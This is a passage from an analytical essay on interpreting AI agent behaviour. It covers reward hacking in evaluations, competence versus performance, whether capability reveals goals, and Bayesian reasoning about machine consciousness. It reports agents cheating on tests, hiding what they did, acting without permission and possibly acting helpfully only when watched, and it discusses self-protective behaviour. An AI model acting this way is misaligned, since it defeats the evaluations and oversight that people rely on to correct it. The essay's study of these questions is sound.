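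The motive is often unclear too, because some agents may not realise that they are breaking a rule. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, perhaps because some had misunderstood what was allowed. An evaluator can test this by stating the rule plainly. In the tests that Kouremetis describes, explicit prohibitions and warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Misunderstanding may therefore explain much of the cheating, though the threat of failing the task may also have deterred some agents.

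It can't explain all of the cheating, because eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes break such rules while referring to them in their reasoning.

None of this establishes self-interest. An agent that cheats to pass a test may be trying to complete its task, and an agent that goes ahead without permission may be too eager to finish its user's work. Hiding what it did is more worrying because it makes the agent harder to correct, but the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra don't show why the model hid its actions. Zeff's account also doesn't show that the model's greater capability caused its worse conduct, since OpenAI may have changed several parts of its training at once.

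It is also uncertain how much a model's minor cheating reveals about its behavior in serious situations. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) repeats the claim that minor cheating predicts serious misconduct. The claim has some support. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. But a model may also cheat on small tasks because nothing in them suggests that the rules matter. To test the claim, evaluators would need to vary the stakes while keeping the shortcut the same.

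### Does a foolish mistake show a lack of intelligence?

Psychologists distinguish what someone can do from what she does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail it despite being competent because she is anxious.

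A test can understate a model's ability if it also requires a skill it isn't meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied", both by asking the models which sentence was better and by comparing the probabilities the models gave to each. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because answering the question also requires the separate skill of judging grammar explicitly.

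Unequal conditions can mislead researchers too. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

A single foolish mistake is therefore weak evidence of low intelligence. Half of the MIT students Frederick tested missed at least one of his three short problems, which doesn't show that they lack intelligence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of how well people perform.

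Still, anyone who claims that an AI agent could have done a task it failed should say what got in the way, remove it, and see whether performance recovers. Otherwise the claim could excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (the answer is MNQ). Models did well on these, but worse when researchers scrambled the order of the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Giving the models a counting tool is a fair test of that reply. If they still fail, Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion has stronger support.

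Critics can object that human and machine errors differ in kind. If a mathematician gets a simple sum wrong, we assume she is tired, because people don't usually learn calculus without learning to add. A language model may have learned to answer hard exam questions from similar examples and still lack an easier skill, so excuses that make sense for people may not apply to it.

This is a good reason to test each skill separately. But it also weakens the argument that a model can't really reason because it made a silly mistake. That argument works only if the model's skills fit together as a person's do. Millière and Rathkopf suggest judging a method by whether it works on new problems. By that test, a model that adds by an unfamiliar but general method is competent at addition, while one that looks up memorised sums isn't, even if it gets every familiar sum right.

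For the theatre manager, the agent's competence may matter less than its performance, because she is €300 over budget whether it couldn't do the sum or could but left out the tax. But the cause determines whether she should add a checking step or find a different agent.

### Does high capability show sensible or selfish goals?

Developers select agents for finishing tasks, so an agent with a high capability score on long tasks can probably keep to a plan on similar work. We can't infer from the score whether it will follow the plan its user wants, or whether it will be as reliable on unfamiliar work.

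The human evidence doesn't help much either. More intelligent people tend to be somewhat more rational, but they also share a biology, similar needs and years of living with others. We can't assume that a correlation among people holds for systems that share none of this. In the economic games, some highly capable models almost always cooperated and others almost never did.

Good conduct can be weaker evidence of good goals when an agent is highly capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent with bad goals may act helpfully because doing so serves those goals. A simple program can't do this, because it can't recognise a test or foresee what will happen if it fails, but a very capable agent might. Evaluators should therefore check whether the agent's conduct changes when it has less reason to think anyone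 is watching.

Similarly, a capable agent could protect itself more effectively if it wanted to, but its skill is no evidence that it has this selfish goal. In the theatre example, the evidence about its goals comes from replacing the subscription with costumes, and a perfect score on the arithmetic would add nothing to that evidence.

### Is irrational behaviour evidence against consciousness?

Some people see an AI system contradict itself or act against its own advantage and conclude that nobody is "in there". Bayes' rule shows how much such behaviour should change our minds. In its odds form, the rule is

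odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | conscious) / P(evidence | not conscious)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the evidence hardly matters.

Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that a system is conscious, a number chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. She then learns that the system sometimes acts irrationally. Nearly all conscious people do so too, so let the probability of this evidence be 0.99 if the system is conscious. If it isn't conscious, the probability can't be higher than 1. Even in that extreme case, the new odds are

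0.25 × 0.99 / 1 = 0.2475

This is a probability of 19.8%. Learning that the system is sometimes irrational has lowered her estimate by 0.2 percentage points at most.

Unselfish behaviour is no better as evidence against consciousness. People give money to strangers, and some die to save others. A system that gives away its points or lets someone switch it off is doing something a conscious being could also do.

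The figure of 0.99 comes from people, whose errors differ from those of machines, and a conscious machine might be far more rational than we are. If only half of conscious machines ever acted irrationally, while all unconscious ones did, irrational behavior would be real evidence against consciousness, lowering the odds to 0.125 and the probability to 11%. But anyone defending those numbers would have to explain why consciousness should make a machine more rational when it hasn't had that effect on us.

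An error that people almost never make counts against consciousness in a machine only if it is less likely in a conscious machine than in an unconscious one. For example, when researchers asked the version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code who it was, it described itself as five different characters. That would be very surprising in a healthy person. But if the error results from narrow training that would affect conscious and unconscious machines in the same way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the error is not evidence either way.

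Coherent self-interest doesn't establish consciousness either. A laptop that switches to its battery during a power cut keeps itself running, but nobody takes this as a sign that it feels anything. Language models learn from text by people who fear death and argue for their own interests, so a model might behave the same way without any experience. Suppose self-protective behaviour has a probability of 0.6 in a conscious model and 0.5 in an unconscious one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which raises the 20% estimate to 23%.

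Ten such incidents would not necessarily make a strong case either. If each were independent evidence, the combined ratio would be 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the estimate would rise to 61%. But if all ten come from the same training, they are closer to one piece of evidence repeated ten times.

Millière and Rathkopf's argument about competence doesn't settle whether a machine is conscious. A machine that adds correctly by an unfamiliar method can still add, because being able to add just means reliably getting the right answers. Consciousness isn't the ability to get right answers, so even perfectly rational behaviour would leave open whether the machine feels anything.
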